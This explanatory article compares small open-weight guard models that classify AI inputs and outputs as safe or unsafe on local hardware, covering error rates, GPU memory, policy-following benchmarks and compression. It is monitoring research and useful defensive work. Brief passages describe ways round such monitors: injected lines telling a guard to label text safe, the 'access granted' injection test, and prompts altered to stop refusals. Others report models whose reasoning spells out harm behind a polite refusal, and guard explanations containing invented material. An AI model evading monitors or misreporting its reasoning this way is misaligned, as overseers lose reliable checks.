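# Small Open-Weight Guard Models on Local Hardware: How Well They Monitor AI Systems

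## Guard models, their error rates and the limits of local hardware

A guard model is an AI model that reads text going into or coming out of another AI system and labels it safe or unsafe, sometimes adding the category of harm. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and run them on their own machines. This makes them useful to hospitals, banks, law firms and government offices that are not allowed to send patient files or case papers to an outside company. An organisation that runs its AI in-house also goes without the abuse monitoring that AI companies do on their own servers. A guard model on the same local hardware is the obvious substitute, but its quality depends on how often it is wrong and how large a guard model the hardware can run.

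### Where a guard sits and how it arrives at a label

An input guard screens the user's prompt, and an output guard screens the main model's answer before the user sees it. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the purpose of each. Input guards stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and blocking a prompt before it reaches the main model saves the computation needed to answer it. Output guards catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. The delay from an output guard is harder to hide, because an input check can run while the main model is working, but an output check may mean holding back finished text until the guard has labeled it. Some products screen only prompts or only answers.

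Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, had three main complaints about the automated content filters that preceded guard models: they did not distinguish between what a user writes and what an AI answers, they enforced one fixed policy, and customers could use them only through the maker's servers. The group, at Meta, further trained the smallest version of the company's Llama 2 language model on several thousand labelled prompts and responses. Each request to the resulting guard has four parts: a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the AI, the conversation, and the format for the answer. In Meta's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the AI suggests stealing one from the zoo. The guard classifies the question as safe and the answer as unsafe, under criminal planning.

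Underneath, the guard is still a language model. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard so that the first token is always "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token serves as a score. Google's guard works the same way with "Yes" and "No", where "Yes" means that the text breaks the rule. *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the formula:

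$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T)+\alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T)+\exp(LL(\text{No})/T)+2\alpha}$$

Here $LL$ is the log-likelihood of a token, and $T$ and $\alpha$ are settings that soften the score. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the values Google used in its evaluation, the formula reduces to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, the score is 0.33. The guard flags text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses, so this text would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.25.

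The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", for content that some organisations would block and others would allow. The team also built a streaming version that scores an answer token by token as the main model writes it, so it doesn't have to wait for the whole text.

### Counting the errors

Every screened message falls into one of four groups. Harmful messages are either flagged (true positives, $TP$) or let through (false negatives, $FN$). Safe messages are either flagged (false positives, $FP$) or let through (true negatives, $TN$). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

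$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{miss rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}=1-\text{recall}$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Most comparisons of guards first report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the guard benchmark *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the miss rate the false negative rate and the false-alarm rate the false positive rate. Artificial Analysis reports specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

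A guard model with respectable error rates can still create a lot of review work. Suppose an organisation's AI handles 100,000 messages a day, 1% of them harmful, and its guard has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The guard would flag 800 of the 1,000 harmful messages and miss 200. It would also flag 4,950 of the 99,000 safe ones. Staff would have 5,750 flagged messages to review, of which about 14% would be harmful (the guard's precision). At a minute per message, this would take about 96 hours of work a day.

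Precision is low because of the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful. Safe messages outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Raising recall to 90% would halve the misses but increase precision only to about 15%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% instead would increase precision to about 62%.

F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are unsafe, so published scores are a poor guide to how a guard will perform on a given office's traffic. In TRACE, 57% of the prompts are unsafe, compared with roughly 7% in ToxicChat, a widely used set of real chatbot prompts. If its recall stayed at 80% and its false-alarm rate at 5%, the guard in the example would have an F1 of 0.87 on a test mixed like TRACE, 0.65 on one mixed like ToxicChat, and 0.24 on the organisation's own messages.

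Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Artificial Analysis advises consumer chat services to favour letting safe content through, and clinical or safety-critical systems to favour recall and accept more false alarms. That advice is sensible, but someone has to review the extra alarms. Otherwise the guard blocks the flagged messages, and the clinicians who wrote them bear the consequences.

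### What fits on one machine

The main open guard families are small general-purpose language models retrained for classification. For example, NVIDIA built one guard model on Meta's Llama 3.1 (*llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, 2025) and another on Google's Gemma 3 (*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, 2026). In the table, B stands for billion parameters and M for million.

| Family | Maker | Sizes | Released |
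|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 7B (first version); 1B and 8B (version 3); 12B (version 4) | December 2023 (first version); April 2025 (version 4) |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B, 27B | July 2024 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7B | 2024 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba's Qwen team | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | September 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B, 120B | October 2025 |
| Nemotron guards | NVIDIA | 8B (Safety Guard v3); 4B (3.5 Content Safety) | August 2025; June 2026 |
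| Granite Guardian | IBM | 8B (version 4.1); 38M (hate, abuse and profanity only) | April 2026 (version 4.1) |

The date for Llama Guard 4 comes from NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025), and the date for Granite Guardian 4.1 comes from its listing on Ollama, a program for running models locally. Wu and colleagues also tested the PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard families, in sizes from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

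Nearly all of these need a graphics processor (GPU) to be usable in live traffic. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guards mostly have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and take seconds per check on an ordinary processor. So the question for a local deployment is usually how much GPU memory the guard takes up, and the arithmetic is simple. Modular's *Calculating GPU memory for LLMs* sets it out:

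$$\text{memory in GB} = P \times \frac{Q}{8} \times (1+\text{overhead})$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $Q$ is the number of bits used to store each one. An 8-billion-parameter guard at the common setting of 16 bits needs 16 GB for its parameters alone. Storing them in fewer bits, called quantization, reduces that to 8 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. The overhead is working memory. Much of it goes to the KV cache, which NVIDIA explains stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Modular puts the overhead at 10 to 30% in typical use. At 20%, the 16-bit guard needs 19.2 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card if nothing else is using the card's memory.

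The guard often will not fit, because it shares the machine with the model it screens, which is usually much larger. Lenovo's sizing guide, which uses the same 20% overhead, gives 168 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. At 4 bits the figure drops to 42 GB, which leaves 6 GB for everything else on a server with 48 GB of GPU memory. An 8-billion-parameter guard fits in that space at 4 bits (4.8 GB with overhead) but not at 8 bits (9.6 GB), and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard does not fit even at 4 bits. These figures are rules of thumb. Long documents and many simultaneous users enlarge the cache, and the guard may be the first to run out of memory.

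Measured memory use varies even more widely. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) lists between 1 and 2 GB for Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier, and up to 78 GB for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning. GuardReasoner's largest version has only 8 billion parameters, so most of that is probably cache space that the serving software reserved in advance. An organisation can change how much is reserved, within limits.

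Local hardware limits processing time as well as memory. A guard that answers in one or two words spends almost no time writing. In the production system that *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes, reading the prompt accounts for most of the delay, so longer texts take longer to check. Checking both sides of an exchange means reading the user's message twice, because Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies one template for the user's message and another for the AI's answer, and the answer template must include the user's message as context. With a 3,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, Llama Guard 4 reads 3,000 tokens on its first run and 3,500 on its second, plus the list of categories each time. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 can label prompt and answer in a single call, but the label on the prompt then arrives only after the main model has finished, too late to stop it from processing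 a jailbreak. If checks arrive faster than the machine can finish them, they wait in a queue.

*Persona Guardrail* caps inputs at 4,096 tokens to keep reading time down. It rejects anything longer without screening it, which affects 2.1% of its traffic. An office whose staff paste in whole contracts or medical records would presumably have a much larger share of its inputs rejected, and most of the rejected documents would be harmless.

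### The economies and what they risk

Choosing a smaller guard is the most direct way to reduce cost and delay, and makers encourage it for live traffic. The ShieldGemma team suggests its smaller sizes where cost and delay matter, and Meta still recommends the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 for edge devices, meaning phones and other hardware outside a data centre. Smaller guards will probably miss more text whose harm depends on context or specialist knowledge. Some also detect fewer kinds of harm. IBM recommends its main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks, and suggests a 38-million-parameter model that recognises hate, abuse and profanity when limits on cost or delay are tighter. Even if it worked perfectly, that model would let through a polite request for help with fraud, because the request contains none of these.

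Quantization rounds a guard model's parameters. This shifts its scores slightly and can flip a label when the score is close to the threshold. These flips can produce misses or false alarms, and an operator cannot tell which without testing. A threshold tuned on the 16-bit version may be wrong for the 4-bit version.

Several recent guards can reason in writing before they answer, and IBM and NVIDIA both provide a switch to turn this off. Turning it off saves a lot of time, because a model can read a prompt's tokens all at once but must write its own one by one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends reasoning for nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and for cases where a well-explained label matters more than speed. Without reasoning, errors are to be expected on rules with exceptions. The guard might block a pharmacist's question about lethal doses, or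 pass a dangerous question phrased like a pharmacist's. Reviewers also lose the written explanation that would help them spot the mistake. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of its total computing power in some recent launches, a share that a hospital with two graphics cards may not be able to spare.

The remaining way to reduce the computing load is to check only part of the traffic. OpenAI does a version of this, using small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out content in sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. Harmful messages missed at either stage get through, so if the first stage picks out 95% of them and the second recognises 80% of those, the two together catch 76%. OpenAI also runs some reviews after the answer has been sent, which keeps the service fast but means the user may have read a harmful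 answer before anyone can intervene.

Random spot checks take the least compute but leave the most messages unchecked. If the organisation in the earlier example screened one message in ten, it would have only 495 false alarms a day. The guard would check about 100 of the 1,000 harmful messages and flag 80, so 920 would get through. A better guard would barely help, since even a perfect one would miss the 900 it never checked.

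## Small guards that follow a written policy: gpt-oss-safeguard against GPT-5

Many guards recognise only the kinds of harm that their makers trained them on. A hospital that wanted to let pharmacists ask about lethal doses, or to stop staff from looking up a colleague's medical history, would have to retrain such a guard. With a runtime policy, the organisation instead writes its rules in plain language and sends them to the guard with each message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. In OpenAI's own tests, it applied written policies about as accurately as GPT-5, the company's flagship model at the time.

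### From policy to label

OpenAI contrasts its guard with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy. To build one, people label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns what the unsafe examples have in common. Changing a rule means labelling new examples and training the classifier again.

A request to gpt-oss-safeguard contains the policy and the content to judge, which can be a single message or a whole conversation. The model writes its reasoning about how the rules apply, then gives a label. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and can read the reasoning afterwards. If the model keeps misapplying a rule, the operator can reword the rule and try again without any training. The rules don't have to concern safety. One of OpenAI's examples is a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

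OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement fine-tuning. The model received a policy and some content, reasoned about them and produced a label. It earned a reward when the label matched the judgment of human experts, so training reinforced reasoning that led to correct labels. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight implementation of this approach, built on its general-purpose gpt-oss models.

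The models' written reasoning can be unreliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says the company put no direct training pressure on this text, and warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy in the request. A compliance officer using these explanations as an audit record would have to check them against the policy.

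The names of the two versions give their approximate size in billions of parameters. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 billion parameters for the smaller version, with 3.6 billion active per token, and 117 billion for the larger, with 5.1 billion active. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into blocks and use only a few blocks per token. This makes them fast for their size but saves no memory, because the next token may need different blocks. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, the smaller version needs about 13 GB at 4 bits per parameter and the larger about 70 GB. The smaller therefore fits on a 16 GB card, while the larger needs an 80 GB data-centre card to itself.

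### What OpenAI measured

In its internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and asked it to classify each item under all of them. Multi-policy accuracy is the share of items for which every label matches the reference, so a model that gets four policies right and one wrong gets no credit for that item.

OpenAI also tested the models on a public moderation dataset it published in 2022 and on ToxicChat, the public set of real chatbot prompts mentioned earlier. In the table, gpt-5-thinking is the reasoning version of GPT-5, and the gpt-oss models are the ones OpenAI used to build gpt-oss-safeguard.

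| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The training improved multi-policy accuracy far more than model size did. It added 11.5 points for the smaller model and 13.8 for the larger one, whereas going from 20 to 120 billion parameters added only 0.4 points before training and 2.7 after it. Someone with a single modest graphics card can therefore run the smaller model and lose little of this accuracy.

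The smaller guard's 0.4-point lead over gpt-5-thinking is best read as a tie. OpenAI does not give the number of test items, but with 1,000 of them each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. All the models got at least one label wrong on roughly half the items or more, including Safety Reasoner at 47.8%. These failure rates overstate how often the models misjudge a single policy, because one wrong label fails the whole item. If each item came with five policies and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies either, so nobody outside the company can do this conversion properly.

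The models score much closer to each other on the public sets. The guards beat gpt-5-thinking by 3.1 points on one and lose by 1.1 to 1.7 points on the other, and even the untuned models are within about five points of the best score. These sets require a simpler judgment, and special training helps less with it. F1 also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, and gpt-oss-safeguard had low recall in an independent test covered later.

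OpenAI trained the guard, ran the internal test and decided which labels were correct. It also trains its main models on its safety policies, so gpt-5-thinking probably had some prior exposure to the material. The results support the limited conclusion that a small model trained to apply policies the way its maker's experts do can match a 2025 frontier model at that task. They don't establish how well the small model would apply a hospital's rules as the hospital's own staff understand them.

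### How much of OpenAI's system a local operator can copy

Safety Reasoner is the slower second stage of the two-stage system described in the previous section. When OpenAI releases a model, it often starts with strict policies and spends a lot of compute on safety reasoning, which reached 16% of total compute in some launches. It then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are in practice. For image generation and OpenAI's video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner also checks outputs step by step during generation to block unsafe ones in real time.

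A local operator can copy the two-stage arrangement, but with weaker parts. Safety Reasoner, which scored 5.9 points higher than the best open version, is not available for download. The classifiers in OpenAI's first stage resemble the ones behind its Moderation API, an online service, so an organisation that cannot send data out would have to use another open guard for that stage. It would also need its own experts to label a sample of messages to tell whether a reworded policy was an improvement.

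Computing time is a more serious constraint. Researchers at the bank Capital One timed the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on four A100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Their paper, *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), reports an average of 8.1 seconds per item at low reasoning effort, 22.1 at medium and 63.0 at high. Checking the 100,000 daily messages in the previous section's example one after another would take about 226 hours at low effort. If the reasoning model checked only the 5,750 messages that a fast guard flags, it would need 13 hours at low effort and 101 at high. Serving software can shorten these times by processing several items at once, but few hospitals have four A100s to set aside for a guard. So checking flagged messages looks feasible at low effort but probably not at high effort.

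The time and computing power the model needs is one of two limitations that OpenAI states. The other is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning from a policy, so OpenAI suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Few law firms or clinics have that many examples, and OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for that situation.

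OpenAI found another weakness when it tested the guard as a chatbot, a use it advises against. In one test, the user's message tries to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller guard resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the model it came from. OpenAI did not repeat this test with the model working as a classifier. But guards read text written by the people they are screening, who could add a line telling the guard to label the message safe. Operators should test this before relying on the guard.

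### Shieldstral and AdaGuard

In August 2026, the French AI company Mistral released Shieldstral, a much smaller policy-following guard with 3 billion parameters. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) turns every policy into a yes-or-no question. Each request contains an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the text or image to judge. The model answers with a single token, "yes" or "no", without writing any reasoning, and its score works the same way as in Google's ShieldGemma.

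A guard like this is hard to train because it can get most answers right by noticing that a text is nasty and ignoring the question. The Mistral team therefore had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. The guard saw each rewritten text with a question about each rule, and the correct answer was "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Training on public datasets alone gave an F1 of 61.1% on a validation set of narrow categories. Adding about 4.4 million of these examples raised it to 84.4%, and merging the result with two other versions of the model raised it to 88.7%.

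For the final test of adaptability, the team wrote a separate list of categories and used different language models to generate the examples. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, against 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The two tied at 84.9% averaged over public text benchmarks, but their scores on some of those benchmarks differed widely. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, reports 84.1% for Shieldstral and 79.8% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on ToxicChat, but 70.3% and 83.9% on the prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual set. Mistral compared its model only with other open guards, and its adaptability test uses short, single questions, which are much easier to apply than a policy full of exceptions.

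Shieldstral suits local use in some respects. It fits on a 16 GB card without quantization, and Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* notes that the company offers no hosted version. But it answers only one question per call. To check a 3,000-token document against 14 rules, the model would have to read it 14 times, or 42,000 tokens in all. The server cannot reuse its work from the first reading, because Mistral's format puts the question before the document, and the question changes how the model processes everything after it. Mistral suggests listing the categories in the instruction and asking once whether the content is unsafe. This takes much less computation, but the single score does not show which rule was broken.

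Capital One's AdaGuard, published in October 2026, checks content against a list of policies in one response. Its main version is a 4-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma 4. It can reason about every policy, about none, or only about those it predicts to be difficult. To teach it when to reason, Kazemi Rad and colleagues had it answer the same question with and without reasoning and compared the two answers. The model received 1.5 points when reasoning corrected a wrong answer and lost 1.25 when reasoning made a correct answer wrong. If both answers were correct and the question was easy, it received only 0.8.

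In this selective mode AdaGuard had an F1 of 88.2% on policies from categories that the researchers had kept out of its training, compared with 86.7% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at low effort. It took 7.5 seconds per item, only slightly less than the larger guard's 8.1. With reasoning off it took 2.6 seconds and scored 86.6%, which may be the more attractive setting for live traffic. (Whether reasoning helps guards in general is a matter for the next section.)

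AdaGuard's 88.2% score counts an item as correct if the model detects that some policy was broken, even if it picks the wrong one. When each policy is scored separately, F1 falls to 80.1%, and to 63.5% on the difficult policies. The test policies came from the same synthetic process as the training policies, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The "Frontier LLMs" section of their table contains only two mid-sized open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-26b. Gemma-4-26b scored 88.8%, slightly above AdaGuard, without any special training as a guard.

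A different guard with the same name came out a month earlier. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), its 8-billion-parameter version identified the exact set of broken rules in 77.1% of examples on its makers' test.

### Against the general models of 2026

GPT-5 is no longer the leading model, and a few studies have compared policy-following guards with its successors and rivals. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at ByteDance, makes the most direct comparison. It tested both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard and ten general models on 1,000 conversations, each paired with policies at three levels of difficulty. The easiest policies have about 16 rules that apply independently. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total. The hardest policies express similar rules in an invented vocabulary, so a model has to learn the concepts from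 the policy itself. A model succeeds only if it names exactly the rules the conversation breaks, typically about six.

| Model | How the model received the policy | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
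| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

When given a whole policy that contained exceptions, the guards almost never found the right set of rules. This matters for these organisations because medical confidentiality and legal privilege consist largely of exceptions. Asking about one rule at a time raised the larger guard's score to 42.3%, higher than GPT-5.5's score with the whole policy.

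That improvement requires about 29 calls per conversation, which would take almost four minutes if they ran one after another at eight seconds each. The researchers had also organised the relevant parts of the policy for each rule in advance. An operator would have to do this by hand, though only once per policy.

General models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the SafePyramid policies, and majority votes among such models decided the correct labels. This may favour GPT-5.5, but human experts agreed with the labels in over 90% of the cases they reviewed, and the gap between 35% and 2% is too large for such a bias to explain. The scores also exclude refusals, which would leave messages unlabelled in live use. When given the whole policy, GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the larger guard.

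Ovalle and colleagues, at the AI company Reflection, compared policy-following guards with three open general models from 2026, giving each the same 14-category policy. The test has 3,195 user requests and 4,338 AI responses. The last two columns of the table show the share of harmful items each model caught when the researchers set its threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items.

| Model | F1, requests | F1, responses | Requests caught | Responses caught |
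|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Shieldstral | 73.5% | 71.0% | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 31.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 81.3% | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 78.6% | 66.1% | 39.5% |

The general models are well ahead on F1. Under the 5% limit, most of that lead disappears, and Shieldstral beats them all on responses. This is because a model that reasons before it answers nearly always gives a score close to 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold throws out many correct flags along with the false alarms. An office with few reviewers may therefore do better with a guard whose scores are more spread out, even if its F1 is lower.

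Reflection was presenting its own guard, Iris, which beat every model in the table on all four measures. Iris cannot follow a policy supplied at runtime. It learned Reflection's policy from about 60,000 labelled records, plus another 107,000 scored by a larger model. Reflection also wrote the test, so Iris's win is not very surprising, but it fits OpenAI's admission that a classifier with enough labelled examples can outperform a guard that reasons from the text of a policy.

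Shieldstral did far worse on ordinary social media posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models Bluesky's full moderation policy, about 3,000 words long, and had them judge 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Human annotators considered 2.7% of the posts unsafe. Shieldstral flagged 34%, with a recall of 96% and a precision of 7%. Google's Gemini 3.5 had a recall of 67% and a precision of 55%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had 58% and 31%. The recall figures rest on only about 27 unsafe posts, and many posts include images. The long policy also poorly suits a guard designed to answer one short question. Still, an operator who pastes in an existing policy document, as many presumably would, could have a third of all traffic flagged for review.

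The best open models in that study were general ones. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.52, against 0.60 for Gemini 3.5, 0.41 for GPT-5.6 and 0.13 for Shieldstral. Together with the results for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26b, this suggests that a recent general model could be used as the guard. At 4 bits, a model of 27 billion parameters needs about 16 GB by the earlier rule of thumb, only 3 or 4 GB more than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. However, it is slower to run. Ovalle and colleagues estimate that Qwen3.8-27B needs almost five times as much computation per item, because all its parameters are active for every token.

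Specialised training can even make a guard less responsive to the policy. *LPG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took messages that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and asked for a new verdict, which should have been "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to follow custom policies, did so in only 36% and kept flagging the now-permitted messages in the rest. Operators can run the same check on any guard they are considering with just a few dozen messages that break a known rule.

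## What a guard loses when it is made smaller: LeanGuard, Qwen3Guard and compressed models

An organisation can reduce the hardware a guard needs by choosing a model with fewer parameters, skipping the written reasoning before the label, or storing each parameter in fewer bits. Cutting parameters lowers some recent guards' F1 by only a point or two on English text, but by much more in other languages. Skipping the reasoning barely lowers scores on standard benchmarks. There is little direct evidence on how using fewer bits affects guards, but results from general models give reason for caution at 4 bits.

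### Fewer parameters

The fairest way to test the effect of size is to compare models from one family, because different makers train on different data. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same 1.19 million examples.

Qwen3Guard's scores depend on how the operator treats its third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. To create the label, the Qwen team split its training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one was stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked items as controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. The label therefore reflects borderline cases in Alibaba's data, which may differ from those in a hospital's data.

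The table shows F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* on seven sets of English prompts. The last row is the unweighted average of each column.

| Test set | 0.6B strict | 0.6B loose | 4B strict | 4B loose | 8B strict | 8B loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 65.1% | 77.7% | 69.5% | 82.8% | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI moderation set | 66.5% | 77.6% | 68.3% | 80.7% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
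| Aegis | 90.8% | 76.9% | 90.8% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.0% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 82.1% | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| HarmBench | 98.7% | 96.1% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7% | 85.1% | 85.6% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 85.6% |
| Average | 84.7% | 84.6% | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |

(The 4B model's 85.6% on WildGuardTest may be a misprint, since the same document gives 88.4% elsewhere.)

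Going from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion lowers the average score by about 1.6 points, but the choice of mode can matter far more. The 8B model scores 14 points lower in strict mode than in loose mode on ToxicChat, and 15 points lower in loose mode than in strict mode on Aegis. The test sets' builders disagreed about borderline prompts, so the model scores higher in the mode that matches each set's standard. The third label helps an operator who knows which standard applies. On ToxicChat, a 4B model trained without the label scored 71.1%, while one trained with it scored 80.9% in loose mode.

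The Qwen team reports higher averages of 88.1%, 89.3% and 90.0% for the three sizes because it uses whichever mode scored better on each test set. Someone screening live traffic has to choose a mode without knowing the correct answers. Choosing the mode after scoring weakens the team's claim that its smallest model rivals or beats guards more than ten times larger. The 0.6B model beats PolyGuard's 7-billion-parameter version, which averages 87.0%, only when the better mode is chosen for each test set. In either fixed mode, all three Qwen3Guard sizes score slightly below PolyGuard. The smallest is still well ahead of Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and averages 75.9%.

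As the model gets smaller, its scores fall more in other languages than in English. On RTP-LX, the multilingual set from the previous section, the strict-mode average falls from 85.0% at 8B to 81.6% at 4B and 74.8% at 0.6B. Between 8B and 0.6B, the English score falls only from 92.1% to 90.2%, while the Arabic score falls from 88.4% to 75.7%. Loose mode is a poor choice here at any size, and even the 8B model scores only 43.5% in Arabic with it. An office whose staff or clients write in several languages should probably avoid the smallest version, even if it scores well in English.

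A small guard can lose even less when it learns from a larger one. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard family from another Alibaba team, which trained the 0.6B version to reproduce the 8B version's probabilities, a technique called distillation. On ten sets of English-style general prompts, the small model averages an F1 of 82.5% and the large one 82.8%. For answers the averages are 84.8% and 85.7%, and on multilingual text the gap is about 3 points. But only the 8B version accepts a runtime policy, because the team skipped that part of the training for the small one. An organisation that chose the small model for its F1 would be limited to Alibaba's categories.

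Wu and colleagues found larger gaps with their TRACE benchmark, which also covers the written reasoning that many AI models produce before answering. A model can politely refuse a request even though its reasoning spells out how to do the harmful thing. The researchers had four models respond to English and Chinese prompts, two ordinary and two altered to stop them refusing. They kept 5,000 combinations of prompt, reasoning and answer, and three larger models labelled each part by majority vote. The table shows F1 for the smallest and largest versions in each guard family.

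| Family | Sizes | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B → 8B | 48.4% → 73.1% | 52.9% → 63.1% | 51.0% → 66.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B → 9B | 49.4% → 60.5% | 53.9% → 59.0% | 50.4% → 57.9% |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B → 8B | 83.5% → 91.2% | 65.9% → 82.6% | 68.7% → 84.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B → 8B | 85.5% → 88.4% | 71.8% → 75.7% | 81.5% → 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B → 8B | 88.2% → 88.3% | 76.6% → 84.3% | 81.7% → 86.1% |

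Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models consistently do better within a family. This holds in every row, but the gain on prompts ranges from almost nothing to 25 points. The largest gain is for Llama Guard 3, whose 1B version Meta recommends for edge devices. Size also predicts performance poorly across families. The 0.6B versions of Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard beat the 8B Llama Guard 3 in all three columns.

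YuFeng-XGuard's near tie on prompts may be misleading, because both sizes may have trained on similar prompts, or even the same ones. TRACE takes its unsafe prompts from a public collection called S-Eval, which Lin and colleagues also used as a foundation for their training data. The small version trails by almost 8 points on reasoning, which Wu and colleagues generated afresh. An operator who wants to screen a local model's reasoning should test the guard on reasoning, because a good result on prompts doesn't show that the guard will do well there.

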